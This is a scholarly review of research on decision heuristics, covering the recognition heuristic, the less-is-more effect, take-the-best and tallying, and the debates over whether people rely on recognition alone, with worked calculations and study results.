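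The effect occurs whenever α is greater than β and both stay constant. A sister who recognises all but one of the *N* cities gets a share α of the *N* − 1 pairs that include the unknown city right. Once she has heard of that city, she gets only a share β of those pairs right, and her answers to all other pairs stay the same. Learning the last name therefore lowers her score by 2(α − β)/*N*, or 0.4 percentage points in the example.

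The eldest sister does worse because she lacks some information that the middle sister has. The middle sister's failure to recognise a city is evidence about its size, and the eldest can't tell which cities her sister doesn't recognise. The result is therefore consistent with the idea that a person with more information can always do at least as well, since they could ignore the extra. If the eldest remembered which 50 names she had learned last, she could treat those cities as unrecognised when comparing them with the others. If her other facts were still right 60 per cent of the time on the remaining pairs, she would then score about 70 per cent and beat her sister.

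### What happens when the validities change

The formula assumes that people use recognition whenever they can and never forget or misremember a name. Its most doubtful assumption is that α and β stay the same as *n* grows. Someone who learns the names of more cities usually picks up facts about them too, which raises β.

Goldstein and Gigerenzer tested this assumption with a program that learned the names of 83 German cities, starting with those that the most students in Chicago had heard of. After each new name, the program took a test on all pairs of cities. When it also learned whether each city had been an exposition site, a cue with a validity of .91, its accuracy still fell once it recognised more than 58 cities. With two cues, it did worse when it recognised all 83 cities than when it recognised only 23. With nine cues, this disadvantage almost disappeared.

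*Recognition-based inference* (Pachur, 2010) examined ten sets of data from real people, on subjects from Swiss cities to hockey players. In all ten, the average α was higher than the average β, so the formula predicts a less-is-more effect. But in nine, people who recognised more options also tended to have a higher β, and Pachur's simulations show that this pattern shrinks or removes the effect. In the hockey data, the share of comparisons in which the less knowledgeable person should do better fell from 2.4 to 0.2 per cent. The effect is often small anyway. With α at .8 and β at .7, the best score is only 2.6 points higher than the score with full recognition, which most experiments are too small to detect.

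The most famous demonstrations are weaker evidence than they seem. When a BBC radio programme asked listeners whether Detroit or Milwaukee has more people, 82 per cent in London correctly chose Detroit, against 65 per cent in New York. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011), in *The recognition heuristic*, call this an informal replication of an earlier result with American and German students. But the programme used a single pair that was already known to favour foreigners, so the result is weak evidence of how the two groups would do on American cities in general. In a study that Pachur co-wrote on the 2004 European football championship, forecasts became steadily more accurate as people recognised more teams.

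### Why ignoring information can improve predictions

The less-is-more effect depends on a gap in someone's knowledge. Other simple rules can beat fuller calculations even when both start from the same facts, because a fuller calculation relies on weights estimated from past cases, and those estimates may be poor.

Suppose a baker wants to know how many more loaves she sells on Saturdays than on Fridays. The true average difference is 2, but it varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 6. If she assumes there is no difference, she is always wrong by 2, a squared error of 4. If she averages the differences over *k* weeks, her estimate is right on average but varies, with an expected squared error of 36/*k*. With four weeks of records, that is 9, so she does better to assume no difference. Averaging is better only with more than nine weeks of records.

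Statisticians express the trade-off in a formula:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

If we use the same method on many samples of data, its bias is the difference between its average answer and the truth, and its variance is how much its answers differ from sample to sample. Noise is the variation that no method can predict. The baker's assumption of no difference has a bias of 2 and no variance. The average has no bias, but its variance is high when she has few records.

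Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves of increasing flexibility to random samples of 30 days from London's daily temperatures in 2000. More flexible curves fit the sampled days more closely, but a fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree 4, best predicted the other days. The more flexible curves also fit chance variation in the sample, a problem statisticians call overfitting. In a second example, they invented a location whose true temperature pattern was a polynomial of degree 3. A curve of degree 2 predicted better than one of degree 10, although the simpler curve could never match the true pattern.

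Take-the-best chooses between two options using the most valid cue on which they differ. It requires less estimation mainly because it ignores how the cues are related. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared it with a more careful version that recalculates the validity of each remaining cue using only the pairs that earlier cues have left undecided. The careful version fits known cases better, but in a test on German city populations it predicted new cases less accurately than ordinary take-the-best.

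They also built an artificial environment in which the careful version did better. Its cues were unrelated to one another, and their importance fell so steeply that take-the-best had no bias. Take-the-best did worse because its variance was higher. So a simple rule's answers are not always more stable, and the bias-variance argument does not favour simple rules in every environment.

### Contests on real data

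The best-known comparison used 20 data sets on subjects such as school dropout rates, house prices and homelessness. The researchers split each set in half at random. They used one half to set the weights, the order of the cues or other settings each method needed, and tested the methods on pairs from the other half. They repeated this 1,000 times.

The methods compared included multiple regression, a standard statistical method for finding the weights in weighted adding, and "minimalist", a rule that works like take-the-best but checks the cues in random order. Todd and Gigerenzer report how well the methods fitted known cases and predicted new ones after the researchers turned every cue into a yes-or-no fact. *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information* (Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig, 2010) adds results for naive Bayes, which weights each cue by the odds that it is right, and for regression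 and take-the-best with the original measurements.

| Method | Cues used, on average | Fitting known cases | Predicting, yes-or-no cues | Predicting, full measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% | – |
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% | 76% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% | – |
| Regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% | 76% |
| Naive Bayes | 7.7 | – | 73% | – |

Regression fitted the known cases best, but its accuracy fell by nine points on new cases, while take-the-best lost four. Overfitting would produce this pattern. On the new cases, take-the-best beat regression by three points, using less than a third of the cues.

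The other two results make take-the-best's win less impressive. Naive Bayes, which uses every cue and its weight, beat it by two points. Regression also did much better when it could use a city's actual temperature or unemployment rate instead of a yes or no, and it then tied with take-the-best. Much of regression's poor result therefore came from the way the researchers had simplified the cues. The tie is still remarkable, because two cities rarely have exactly the same value, so take-the-best in this version almost always decides on a single measurement.

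In 2003, Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with stronger alternatives, including a neural network and a method that builds decision trees, at judging the populations of German cities. Take-the-best matched or beat them all when the methods learned from up to 40 per cent of the cities, and fell behind when they learned from more. But Chater's group tested the methods on all the cities, including those they had learned from, which helps a method that memorises its examples. Brighton repeated the comparison using only new cities for the test, and take-the-best did better than the other methods at every sample size. There were only 83 cities, so this result doesn't show how the methods would compare with thousands of examples.

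In investing, the fuller calculation requires many estimates. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for working out how to divide money among assets to get the best balance of risk and return. His method requires estimates of each asset's expected return, how much that return varies, and how each pair of assets moves together. For ten assets, that makes 65 estimates. Markowitz split his own retirement savings equally. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a comparison of equal splitting with 14 optimising methods on seven investment problems. The optimising methods used ten years of data, but none consistently earned better returns than equal splitting.

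Recognition has also done well in forecasting. German amateur tennis players had heard of about half of the men in the 2004 Wimbledon singles. Ranking the players by how many of these amateurs recognised them correctly predicted 72 per cent of the matches, compared with 69 per cent for the tournament's seeding and 66 per cent for one of the official world rankings. The two researchers who ran the study had expected recognition to fail, because a player's fame lags behind his current form. Another team found much the same result a year later.

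### Where each rule fails

The recognition heuristic is no better than a coin when recognition has nothing to do with the question. Among Swiss cities, recognition has a validity of .86 for population but only .51 for distance from the centre of the country. Gigerenzer and Goldstein say that the rule suits an environment when α is above .5. That is enough to beat guessing, but someone who knows a more reliable fact about the recognised city may do better to use it. (Whether people do so is a separate dispute.)

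Recognition may also be less useful for picking shares than early results suggested. Karlan (2021), in *Reasoning with heuristics*, points out that two later studies, the first of them in a falling market, failed to reproduce the success of portfolios of well-known companies.

Take-the-best does badly when there are many independent cues of similar strength. Suppose seven cues each have a validity of .7, all of them differ between the two options, and their errors are unrelated. Take-the-best uses one cue and is right 70 per cent of the time. Tallying picks the option that most cues favour and is right 87 per cent of the time. But if the seven cues always agree, both rules are right 70 per cent of the time.

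Tallying does worse than take-the-best when one cue is much better than the rest. With three independent cues of validity .9, .6 and .6, take-the-best is right 90 per cent of the time. Tallying is right only 79 per cent of the time, because the two weak cues can outvote the strong one.

Tallying does best against regression when there are few data, the outcome is hard to predict, and the cues overlap. Early research put the limit of this advantage at about ten cases per cue. Overlap helps tallying because it is hard to estimate separate regression weights for two cues that usually go together. Overlap also favours take-the-best over tallying. Regression and other flexible methods should gain on simple rules as data accumulate, because their variance falls while the bias of a simple rule stays the same.

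All these conditions apply only when nobody is tampering with the cues. Companies pay to make their names familiar, so a familiar name can be a poor guide to quality. In a 1990 experiment, people tasted peanut butter from three jars, and most preferred the high-quality one when the jars had no labels. The researchers then put a well-known brand name on one jar and unknown names on the other two. When the well-known name was on a low-quality peanut butter, 73 per cent of people chose it, and only 20 per cent chose the high-quality one under an unknown name. When all three jars held the same peanut butter, 75 per cent preferred the jar with the familiar name.

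Artificially created familiarity can make people's judgements less accurate, even when nobody intends to deceive them. Goldstein and Gigerenzer had Germans learn to recognise unfamiliar American city names over four weeks, and the participants became less accurate at judging which cities were larger. They had heard of these cities only because the experimenters had chosen them, so recognising them was no longer a sign of size.

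Some rules are easier to exploit than others. If a seller can fake the cue that a buyer checks first, a buyer who uses take-the-best will choose the seller's product whenever the competing product lacks that cue. A buyer who tallies seven cues would count the faked cue as only one of seven.

### Is the hard work hidden in the order of the cues?

Take-the-best is easy to use once the cues are in order of validity, but it is hardly simple if a person has to work out that order first. The psychologists Peter Juslin and Magnus Persson counted the steps this takes for the German cities. The 83 cities form 3,403 pairs, and checking nine cues on every pair takes 30,627 comparisons.

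Katsikopoulos and colleagues reply that people can learn from others which cues are good, and that people who must learn for themselves can manage with very few cases. They tested the second claim on 19 of the 20 data sets, letting each method learn from two to ten objects. After learning from seven objects, take-the-best using full measurements predicted 74 per cent of new pairs correctly, close to the 76 per cent it reached after learning from half the objects. With nine cues, learning from seven objects takes only 189 comparisons. Take-the-best was the most accurate method at every sample size from three to ten, and tallying was slightly more accurate with two. Regression did poorly throughout.

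Take-the-best's success depended more on the direction it gave each cue than on the order in which it ranked them. A cue's direction is whether a higher value on the cue points to a higher or a lower value of the thing being judged. A sample of ten objects gave the right direction about 80 per cent of the time. With samples of up to eight objects, take-the-best was more likely to misplace all three of the best cues than to place even one correctly. Order did make some difference, since minimalist, which ignores it, was less accurate.

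This answers the objection for cases where the directions are easy to learn. To find out whether people already know the directions, the researchers asked 50 students in Berlin about 51 cues in ten of the data sets. The students were right 67 per cent of the time. The researchers then ran take-the-best with the direction most students chose for each cue, ranking the cues by how strongly the students agreed. In seven of the data sets, it predicted 68 per cent of pairs correctly, the same as when it learned from half of the actual data.

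In the other three data sets, on highway accidents, fuel consumption and how long mammals sleep, it was right only 42 per cent of the time, worse than tossing a coin. In these data, for example, roads with lower speed limits had more accidents, but many students expected them to have fewer. The researchers chose the three difficult data sets after seeing the answers, so the contrast partly reflects how they divided the sets. Still, take-the-best scored 68 per cent on the same three when it learned the directions from data. The rule was the same in both cases, so the errors came from false beliefs about the cues.

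### Is it rational to use a rule of thumb?

Karlan argues that people who reason by heuristic are often rational, rather than merely excused for falling short of an ideal. In his view, we should compare heuristics with people's flawed attempts to follow ideal rules, such as weighing all the evidence by the laws of probability. If a heuristic gives more accurate answers than these attempts, and accuracy is what matters most in reasoning, then using it is the most rational thing a limited person can do. He calls this a "local rational maximum", which a perfect reasoner could still exceed.

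He supports this by imagining an ideal adviser who knows everything about your situation, including your limits. She would tell you to use the method that will bring you closest to the truth, rather than the one she would use herself, and that method will often be a heuristic.

One objection is that doing your best is not always an achievement. If I can't tell gin from gasoline and serve you gasoline, I may have done as well as I could, but I have achieved nothing. Karlan answers that heuristics are different because their answers are accurate enough for our purposes, as well as the best we can manage. He makes an exception for the recognition heuristic, which he considers a good way to guess but usually not a good basis for belief. A person who can look up the populations of two cities should do that instead.

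The contests support Karlan's first premise less directly than they seem to. He thinks people get confused when they try to take in too much information, but a computer carried out both the simple and the complicated rules in these contests, so confusion couldn't have affected the results. Where the simple rules won, it was because data were scarce, and a reasoner with unlimited computing power would face the same shortage. Such a reasoner might also reach the simple rule by calculation, since some heuristics are limiting cases of Bayesian inference. Showing that people would do worse if they tried to weigh everything would require comparing people who try with people who don't.

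Other critics reject the standard that Karlan wants to keep. Some psychologists argue that we should judge reasoning by whether it helps people reach their goals, not by the laws of logic and probability. The philosopher Adam Morton goes further and denies that there is any coherent concept of rationality. He argues that heuristics work only in particular circumstances, and that it takes a more powerful mind than ours to work out which ones suit us where. If so, people cannot follow the advice to use the best heuristic for their situation.

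Karlan replies that we need a general standard to say what goes wrong when a heuristic fails and what goes right when it works. He also thinks praise and blame depend on such a standard, because if I serve you gasoline, whether I have an excuse depends on whether I was justified in believing it was gin. He agrees that heuristics are reliable only in environments like those we normally meet, whereas valid deduction from true premises leads to true conclusions in any environment.

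This reply does not remove Morton's difficulty. Someone might share the Berlin students' beliefs about highways and use take-the-best to judge which of two roads has more accidents, with no reason to suspect that their cues point the wrong way. Karlan's adviser would know that they will be wrong more often than if they tossed a coin, and would tell them to toss one or, better, to reverse their answers. This person is irrational if being rational means using the method that is in fact most accurate for you, though they could not have known it, but they may be perfectly rational if it means acting sensibly on what you have reason to believe.

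## When people recognise only one option, do they ignore what else they know?

Someone who has heard of Boston usually knows more about it than its name, perhaps that it has famous universities and lies in a crowded part of the United States. If they use the recognition heuristic to judge whether Boston is larger than a city they have never heard of, they ignore all this and infer that Boston is larger because they recognise it. Goldstein and Gigerenzer wrote in 2002 that when a person recognises only one of two objects, "no other information can reverse the choice determined by recognition". Dozens of articles followed, many of them about whether people behave this way.

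### Nine choices in ten

Goldstein and Gigerenzer first asked 22 students at the University of Chicago to compare all pairs of the 25 or 30 largest German cities, and to tick the names they recognised. When students recognised only one city of a pair, they chose it 90 per cent of the time on average, with individual students ranging from 73 to 100 per cent.

In a second experiment, 21 other students had a reason to choose cities they did not recognise. They learned that nine of the 30 largest German cities have a football team in the top division, and that cities with a team are larger than cities without one in 78 per cent of pairs. They also learned the names of four well-known cities that have a team and four that do not. They could look at their notes while comparing the sizes of cities. When a familiar city without a team was paired with an unfamiliar city, the students chose the familiar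 one in 273 of 296 cases (92 per cent), and 12 of the 21 students did so every time.

Goldstein and Gigerenzer concluded that the students had apparently not used the football information. But the information gave them little reason to change their answers. Apart from the eight cities in their notes there were 22 others, five of them with teams. If the unfamiliar city had a team, it was larger with a probability of .78, and if it had none, football was no help. So football alone put the chance that the unfamiliar city was larger at

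(5/22 × .78) + (17/22 × .50) ≈ .56.

When Chicago students recognised only one of two German cities, that city was the right answer about 80 per cent of the time. If we treat the two cues as independent, recognition gives odds of 4 to 1 for the familiar city and football gives odds of about 1.3 to 1 against it, so the combined odds are about 3 to 1 in its favour. A student who carefully weighed both cues would therefore have chosen the familiar city in every critical pair, just like a student who ignored football.

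### Cities that people know to be small

The psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer saw a similar problem in the first experiment. In *Not so fast! (and not so frugal!)* (2003), he points out that most people who recognise Berlin also know that it is one of Germany's largest cities, so almost any theory of judgment predicts that they will choose it.

To separate recognition from known size, he asked 50 people at Stanford University to compare nearby towns, such as Sausalito and Milpitas, with places he had made up, such as Heingjing and Rio Del Sol. People recognised the local town but not the invented one in 81 comparisons, and judged the local town larger in only 37 per cent of them.

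Knowing that a town is small is unusually strong evidence, so Oppenheimer ran a second experiment with places famous for reasons other than size, including Chernobyl, Timbuktu and Nantucket. The 172 students chose the place they recognised in slightly over 40 per cent of 410 comparisons. An invented name can also suggest a place's size, since someone who thinks "Heingjing" sounds Chinese may expect a big city. But the results were the same when both names seemed to come from one country, as with Chernobyl and the invented Svatlanov.

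In their 2011 review, Gigerenzer and Goldstein give two answers. One is that the heuristic applies to inferences, and a person who already knows that Sausalito is small does not need to infer its size from cues. Similarly, they say, nobody who recognises the name of the fraudster Bernard Madoff concludes from this that he was a reputable money manager. They concede that their original article used "further information" and "further cue values" interchangeably, and that this may have contributed to the misunderstanding.

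Their other answer is that Oppenheimer's pairs did not come from any real set of cities, so neither he nor his students could estimate how often recognition would be right. Students comparing Timbuktu with Heingjing may well have suspected a trick, too. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein asked audiences outside the United States whether Detroit or Milwaukee is larger, some people who had never heard of Milwaukee chose it because they thought the question was designed to fool them.

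Oppenheimer had anticipated the reply that people use some other rule for such cities. His task differed from the one in Chicago only in the names. People would have to consider what they know about Chernobyl to realise that they should not rely on recognition, and the heuristic is supposed to spare them that effort. His experiments refute the claim that nothing can override recognition. We learn less from them about pairs of ordinary cities whose sizes people do not know.

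### Matching the heuristic without using it

For ordinary cities, the main evidence is the adherence rate, which can be high even for a person who never uses the heuristic. Someone who has memorised every city's population chooses the recognised city whenever it is larger, so their adherence rate equals the recognition validity. If the recognised city is larger in 88 per cent of pairs, their adherence rate is 88 per cent.

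Hilbig and Richter, in *Homo heuristicus outnumbered*, argue that researchers can easily find high adherence to any rule whose cue is right more often than chance, because other information tends to point the same way. An invented rule shows how. Suppose a "zoo heuristic" tells people to choose the city with a zoo when only one of the two has one, and suppose this is right in 85 per cent of such pairs. People who get 80 per cent of these pairs right for other reasons, and whose mistakes have nothing to do with zoos, will match the rule in

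(.80 × .85) + (.20 × .15) = .71

of their choices. A researcher could report that the zoo heuristic predicts 71 per cent of people's judgments, even if nobody in the experiment had thought about zoos.

Benjamin Hilbig and Rüdiger Pohl proposed a better measure in *Recognizing Users of the Recognition Heuristic* (2008). Someone who relies on recognition alone cannot tell the pairs in which the recognised city is larger from those in which it is smaller. They should choose it equally often in both. The discrimination index is the difference between the two rates:

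DI = (adherence when recognition is right) − (adherence when recognition is wrong).

One index of whether people use knowledge beyond recognition is how often they choose the recognised city when it is larger, minus how often they choose it when it is smaller. A person who relies only on recognition scores zero, apart from chance, and one who has memorised every population scores 1. In one of Hilbig and Pohl's experiments, people chose the recognised city in 82 per cent of the pairs where it was larger and in 76 per cent of those where it was smaller, which gives an index of .06.

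An index reliably above zero means that a person used some knowledge besides recognition, but people can use other knowledge and still score zero. For example, someone who wrongly believes that cities with a bishop tend to be larger may think about bishops in every pair and still be no better at spotting the pairs where recognition fails. The index also can't show what the extra knowledge was. Gigerenzer and Goldstein suggest that it may have been direct knowledge of some cities' sizes, which they do not count against the heuristic.

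### Estimating how often people rely on recognition alone

In 2010, Hilbig, Pohl and Edgar Erdfelder published a model that estimates how often people use the heuristic. It is called the r-model, and it has four parameters:

- *r* is the probability that a person who recognises only one option relies on recognition alone.
- *a* is the recognition validity, the probability that the recognised option is the right one.
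- *b* is the knowledge validity, the probability that a person who uses other knowledge answers correctly.
- *g* is the probability that a guess is right.

As in the less-is-more formula, people guess when they recognise neither city and use other knowledge when they recognise both. Unlike in that formula, when they recognise only one, they choose it on recognition alone with probability *r*. Otherwise, with probability 1 − *r*, they use what else they know, which may lead them to choose either city, and they are right with probability *b*.

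The program estimates the recognition validity directly from the pairs, and the knowledge validity mainly from pairs in which both cities are familiar. It then finds the value of *r* that best accounts for how often people correctly and incorrectly choose the recognised city.

Hilbig and Richter applied the model to an experiment that Richter and Späth published in 2006. In it, German students compared American cities after learning whether some of the cities they recognised had an international airport. The estimates were *r* = .80, *a* = .88, *b* = .59 and *g* = .49.

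We can check these numbers against the adherence rate. In 80 per cent of the relevant pairs, the student relies on recognition and chooses the recognised city. In the other 20 per cent, the student uses knowledge. They then choose the recognised city if it is larger and their knowledge is right (.88 × .59), or if it is smaller and their knowledge is wrong (.12 × .41). Altogether, the probability of choosing the recognised city is

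.80 + .20 × (.88 × .59 + .12 × .41) = .80 + .20 × .57 ≈ .91.

If people relied on recognition alone in 80 per cent of the pairs, we would expect an adherence rate of 91 per cent, which matches the observed rate.

The 91 per cent could also arise if people always rely on recognition but slip in 9 per cent of pairs, by pressing the wrong key or losing concentration. The table shows what each account implies for 1,000 pairs in which a person recognises only one city.

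| City chosen | Probability in the r-model | r-model | Recognition alone, with 9% slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised, and right | *a*(*r* + (1 − *r*)*b*) | 808 | 801 |
| Recognised, but wrong | (1 − *a*)(*r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *b*)) | 106 | 109 |
| Unrecognised, and right | (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)*b* | 14 | 11 |
| Unrecognised, but wrong | *a*(1 − *r*)(1 − *b*) | 72 | 79 |

The two accounts differ by at most seven pairs in a thousand in any row. Under the second account, slips are equally common whether recognition is right or wrong, so the discrimination index should be zero. Under the r-model, it should be (1 − *r*)(2*b* − 1), which is only .036 here. Even so, when Hilbig and Richter pooled all the choices and started from even odds, they put the probability that the r-model was the better of the two at .99.

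The estimate of *r* could be too high. If someone weighs every fact but gives recognition by far the largest weight, the model will attribute nearly all their choices to recognition alone. The model also assumes that people who use other knowledge are equally accurate whether they recognise one city or both, which may not be true.

### Most choices or most people?

Richter and Späth concluded from their experiment that people treat recognition as one cue among others. Students chose the recognised city in 98 per cent of pairs when they had learned that it had an international airport, in 95 per cent when they had learned nothing about an airport, and in 82 per cent when they had learned that it had none. If everyone relied only on recognition, the three figures would be the same.

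Gigerenzer and Brighton looked at each student separately and concluded the opposite, that a majority consistently followed the heuristic. Even when the recognised city had no airport, most students chose it in nearly all of the 32 pairs. The average was lower because a minority chose it much less often.

Hilbig and Richter reply that this assumes what it is meant to prove, since a student's choices can match the heuristic even when the student isn't using it. They fitted the r-model to each of the 28 students and tested whether the student's choices were compatible with an *r* of .96. The choices of 20 students (71 per cent) were not. Gigerenzer and Goldstein object that no theory of judgment predicts 96 per cent of anybody's choices. But Hilbig and Richter also ran a more lenient test, which compared the r-model with a version of the heuristic that allows for slips. The heuristic did better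 for 9 students (32 per cent) and the r-model for 12 (43 per cent), and neither did better for the other 7 (25 per cent). By the discrimination index, 11 students could have been relying on recognition alone.

These classifications of individual students are uncertain. Each student judged about 96 relevant pairs, and with a recognition validity of .88, the recognised city was the smaller one in only about a dozen. Those pairs best distinguish a student who picks the unrecognised city by mistake from one who picks it because of other knowledge, so it is not surprising that the two models tied for a quarter of the students.

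In these data, people relied on recognition alone in about 80 per cent of the relevant choices, but most of them probably did not do so consistently. For example, if all 28 students had used the heuristic in exactly four pairs out of five, it would account for most of the choices, but nobody would be a consistent user. Hilbig and Richter stress that only a minority are consistent users, but acknowledge that people use the heuristic in a substantial share of cases. Gigerenzer and Brighton's claim that a majority are consistent users is less well supported, because it is based on adherence.

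### Adding response times and confidence

If people stop thinking once they notice that they recognise only one of two cities, anything else they know about that city should not affect how long they take. Hilbig and Pohl reported in 2009 that people decided faster when they knew something about the recognised city besides its name. Gigerenzer and Goldstein answer that people recognise large cities faster, and that these are often the ones they know most about. They also say it is still an open question whether people never search their memory for further facts, or recall the facts and then disregard them. If both count as using the heuristic, response times are harder to use as evidence against it.

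In *Processing of recognition information and additional cues*, Glöckner and Bröder (2011) classified 83 students at the University of Erfurt by combining their choices, response times and confidence. The students compared 16 medium-sized American cities, about half of which they recognised. The screen showed whether each city was a state capital, had a bishop and had a major university. Students rated their confidence after each of the 120 choices.

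The researchers compared three kinds of procedure. The first, an extended recognition heuristic, uses recognition first and checks the other cues, in order of validity, only if recognition does not decide. The second was take-the-best, with recognition placed wherever the student ranked it among the cues. The third was a network model that weighs all the cues at once. Under the first two, people should take longer when they have to check more cues, and their confidence should depend on which cue decides. Under the network model, people should be slower and less confident when the evidence for the two cities is close to balanced.

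Of the 80 students the researchers could classify, 62 (77.5 per cent) fitted the network model best. Twelve fitted take-the-best, four fitted the extended recognition heuristic, and two fitted both rules equally well. When the researchers classified students by their choices alone, the network model's share was about 64 per cent, though the difference was not statistically significant. None of the four students who seemed to use the extended recognition heuristic had response times that reliably fitted it.

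The adherence rates would have suggested something very different about which strategies the students used. Take-the-best matched 78 per cent of all choices and the network model 79 per cent, although about five times as many students fitted the network model as fitted take-the-best. The recognition heuristic matched 70 per cent of the choices in the pairs where it applied, even though almost nobody seemed to use it.

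Only 31 per cent of these students thought recognition was the best guide to a city's size, while 49 per cent thought being a state capital was. They had good reason to look beyond recognition because better cues were on the screen. The result is strong evidence that people combine recognition with other facts when those facts are displayed, but someone trying to recall facts about a city doesn't have them on a screen.

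### Which experiments count?

Gigerenzer and Goldstein set three conditions for a fair test. Recognition must be a good guide to the answer, people must draw on their memory, and they must recognise the names from ordinary life rather than from being shown them repeatedly by an experimenter. Glöckner and Bröder's study does not meet the second condition.

This condition is reasonable because, in ordinary life, people have to recognise a city before they can recall anything about it, such as whether it has a university. Recognition therefore differs from the other cues, but this difference disappears when a screen lists the facts for both cities. Searching memory also takes effort, which may encourage people to stop early.

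To test the reply, Glöckner and Bröder (2014), in *Cognitive integration of recognition information and additional cues in memory-based decisions*, repeated their experiment without the display. They had 61 students memorise the three facts about each of the 16 cities, stopping when they got 90 per cent right or after about half an hour. The students found out only afterwards that they would be comparing the cities' populations, and they saw only the names when they did so. The network model fitted 62 per cent of them best, while the recognition heuristic or take-the-best fitted 32 per cent best, up from 22.5 per cent in the earlier study. Relying on memory may therefore increase the use of the simple rules somewhat, but their users were still a minority. The experiment still differs from ordinary life in that the students had learned facts about cities they had never heard of before.

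Thorsten Pachur, Bröder and Julian Marewski came closer to the ideal conditions in 2008. In their third experiment, people judged real cities from memory, recognition was a good guide, and nobody supplied facts about the unrecognised cities. Across the group, people's choices depended on what else they knew about the recognised city, so not everyone ignored that knowledge. But about half the participants chose the recognised city every time, even when they knew three facts that counted against it.

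Gigerenzer and Goldstein see this as strong support. They argue that if most people weighed recognition against stronger contrary evidence, most should almost never choose the recognised city in such cases, and very few people behave like that. The argument holds only if the contrary evidence really is stronger. When people know nothing about the other city, a fact about the recognised city may count against it only weakly, as in the football experiment. If the recognised city has no airport, the unfamiliar one may well have none either. Someone who weighed all the evidence could then choose the recognised city every time.

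Richter and Späth's airport experiment is therefore especially important, because defenders of the heuristic accept it as a test. Gigerenzer and Brighton called it "the perfect test for the heuristic". Students judged real cities from memory and recognised them from ordinary life, and recognition was right 88 per cent of the time. The objection about cues on a screen does not apply to Hilbig and Richter's reanalysis of the experiment.

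Defenders of the recognition heuristic have also asked critics to specify what people do instead. People who choose the unrecognised city might be guessing or using some other single cue, neither of which requires weighing cues. In 2010, Marewski and colleagues tested the heuristic against five models that combine recognition with other cues, and none predicted people's judgments better. Glöckner and Bröder respond that none of the five models combined all the relevant information in a weighted sum, and that comparing how often people's choices match each model's predictions is a poor way to identify the process they use. Their own studies did include a precisely specified rival model, which did better than the heuristic. In *On the role of recognition in consumer choice*, Hilbig (2014) accepts that earlier critics had not shown that any fully specified alternative does better for consumer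 choice. He describes the support for the heuristic in judgments of fact as "at best, mixed".

Some critics came to feel that the heuristic's proponents kept changing their claims. Marewski, Pohl and Vitouch (2011) discuss this complaint in *Recognition-based judgments and decisions*, their introduction to a journal issue that they edited together despite disagreeing about the heuristic. They write that researchers several times published results that seemed to refute it, and that its proponents answered that they had meant something else. The complaint seems unfair about memory, since Gigerenzer and Goldstein had proposed the rule as a model of inference from memory in 1996. It is fairer about Oppenheimer's small towns, because the 2002 article did say that no other information could reverse the choice.

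Gigerenzer and Goldstein now say that a person first notices that they recognise only one option, then judges whether recognition is a sensible guide to the question. They cite a brain-imaging study in which a region linked to evaluation was more active when people compared the sizes of two cities than when they only said whether they recognised a name. This fits a separate evaluation step, but comparing two cities involves evaluation on almost any theory. Hilbig and Richter complain that nobody has specified how people know when to trust recognition. Without such an account, a researcher can explain any choice against recognition by saying the person decided not to use the heuristic.

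### How sure people are that they recognise a name

The experiments so far treat recognition as yes or no. Erdfelder, Küpper-Tetzel and Mattern (2011), in *Threshold models of recognition and the recognition heuristic*, connect it to theories of memory in which a name can be in one of three states. From highest to lowest, a person is certain that they know the name, unsure, or certain that they don't know it. People who are unsure guess when an experimenter asks whether they recognise the name. Under the paper's memory-state heuristic, people prefer the option in the higher state, and they rely on recognition most when they are certain that they know one name and don't know the other.

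The memory-state heuristic predicts that people who know something about a city will rely on recognition more often than people who know only its name, because they are more likely to be certain that they recognise it. The original heuristic implies no difference, and many critics would expect less reliance, because people have more to weigh. An extended version of the r-model, fitted to 16 published data sets, supports the memory-state heuristic. The estimate of *r* was higher when people had further knowledge in every data set except one, in which they had to answer quickly.

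The result counts against the claim that only a yes-or-no judgment of recognition matters, but it is weaker evidence against the view that people weigh everything they know. What people know about a familiar city mostly suggests that it is large, whether or not it is larger than the other city in the pair. If they add such facts to recognition, they will choose the familiar city more often in both kinds of pair, and the model's estimate of reliance on recognition alone may include these extra choices.

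Choices alone may not be enough to separate these explanations. *Application of MPT Model in Recognition Heuristic*, a 2021 review, suggests extending the r-model to include response times. Gutkin and Heck (2025), in *Extensions of multinomial processing tree models for continuous variables*, compare ways of doing this for the family of models that includes the r-model. They simulated a task in which people identify weapons, which has two rival models that are statistically equivalent when researchers look only at the responses. For recognition, response times might help to distinguish a person who chooses a city knowing only its name from one who recalls several facts about it and makes the same choice.

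## How often do people use heuristics when the information is in front of them?

The recognition heuristic is hard to test partly because researchers cannot see which facts about a city a person recalls. Many experiments avoid this by showing people all the facts in a table. People choose between two homes, job candidates or politicians, and researchers work out which procedure best fits each person's choices. When Glöckner and Bröder displayed facts about American cities, a model that weighs all the facts fitted about three quarters of their students. In the more recent studies below, the share of people who seem to weigh all the facts ranges from 30 to 69 per cent.

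### How strategy classification works

Strategy classification identifies the decision procedure that best explains each person's choices. The researcher lists candidate procedures, such as take-the-best, tallying and weighted adding, and works out which option each one predicts for every pair. People make mistakes, so each procedure also has an error rate, the chance that someone following it picks the other option. The researcher then calculates how probable the person's actual choices are under each procedure, and assigns the person to the one that makes them most probable.

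Suppose someone makes 30 choices. Take-the-best and weighted adding predict the same option in 20 pairs, and the person picks it in 19 of them. In the other ten pairs, the person sides with take-the-best seven times and with weighted adding three times. Take-the-best therefore matches 26 of the 30 choices and weighted adding matches 22. If a procedure matches *k* choices and has an error rate of *e*, the probability of the whole set of choices is

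(1 − *e*)<sup>*k*</sup> × *e*<sup>30 − *k*</sup>,

which is highest when *e* equals the share of mismatches. With the best error rate for each procedure, the choices are about 275 times as probable under take-the-best as under weighted adding, although the adherence rates, 87 and 73 per cent, are not very far apart. The whole difference comes from the ten pairs on which the procedures disagree.

Classification is harder when researchers do not know how much a person cares about each attribute and have to estimate the weights from the same choices. Weighted adding can then always fit the choices at least as well as take-the-best, because extreme weights make it produce the same choices. To make the comparison fair, researchers average the fit over all the weights the person might have had. This gives less credit to a procedure that could have produced many different patterns of choices, so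 when both procedures fit equally well, researchers classify the person as using take-the-best.

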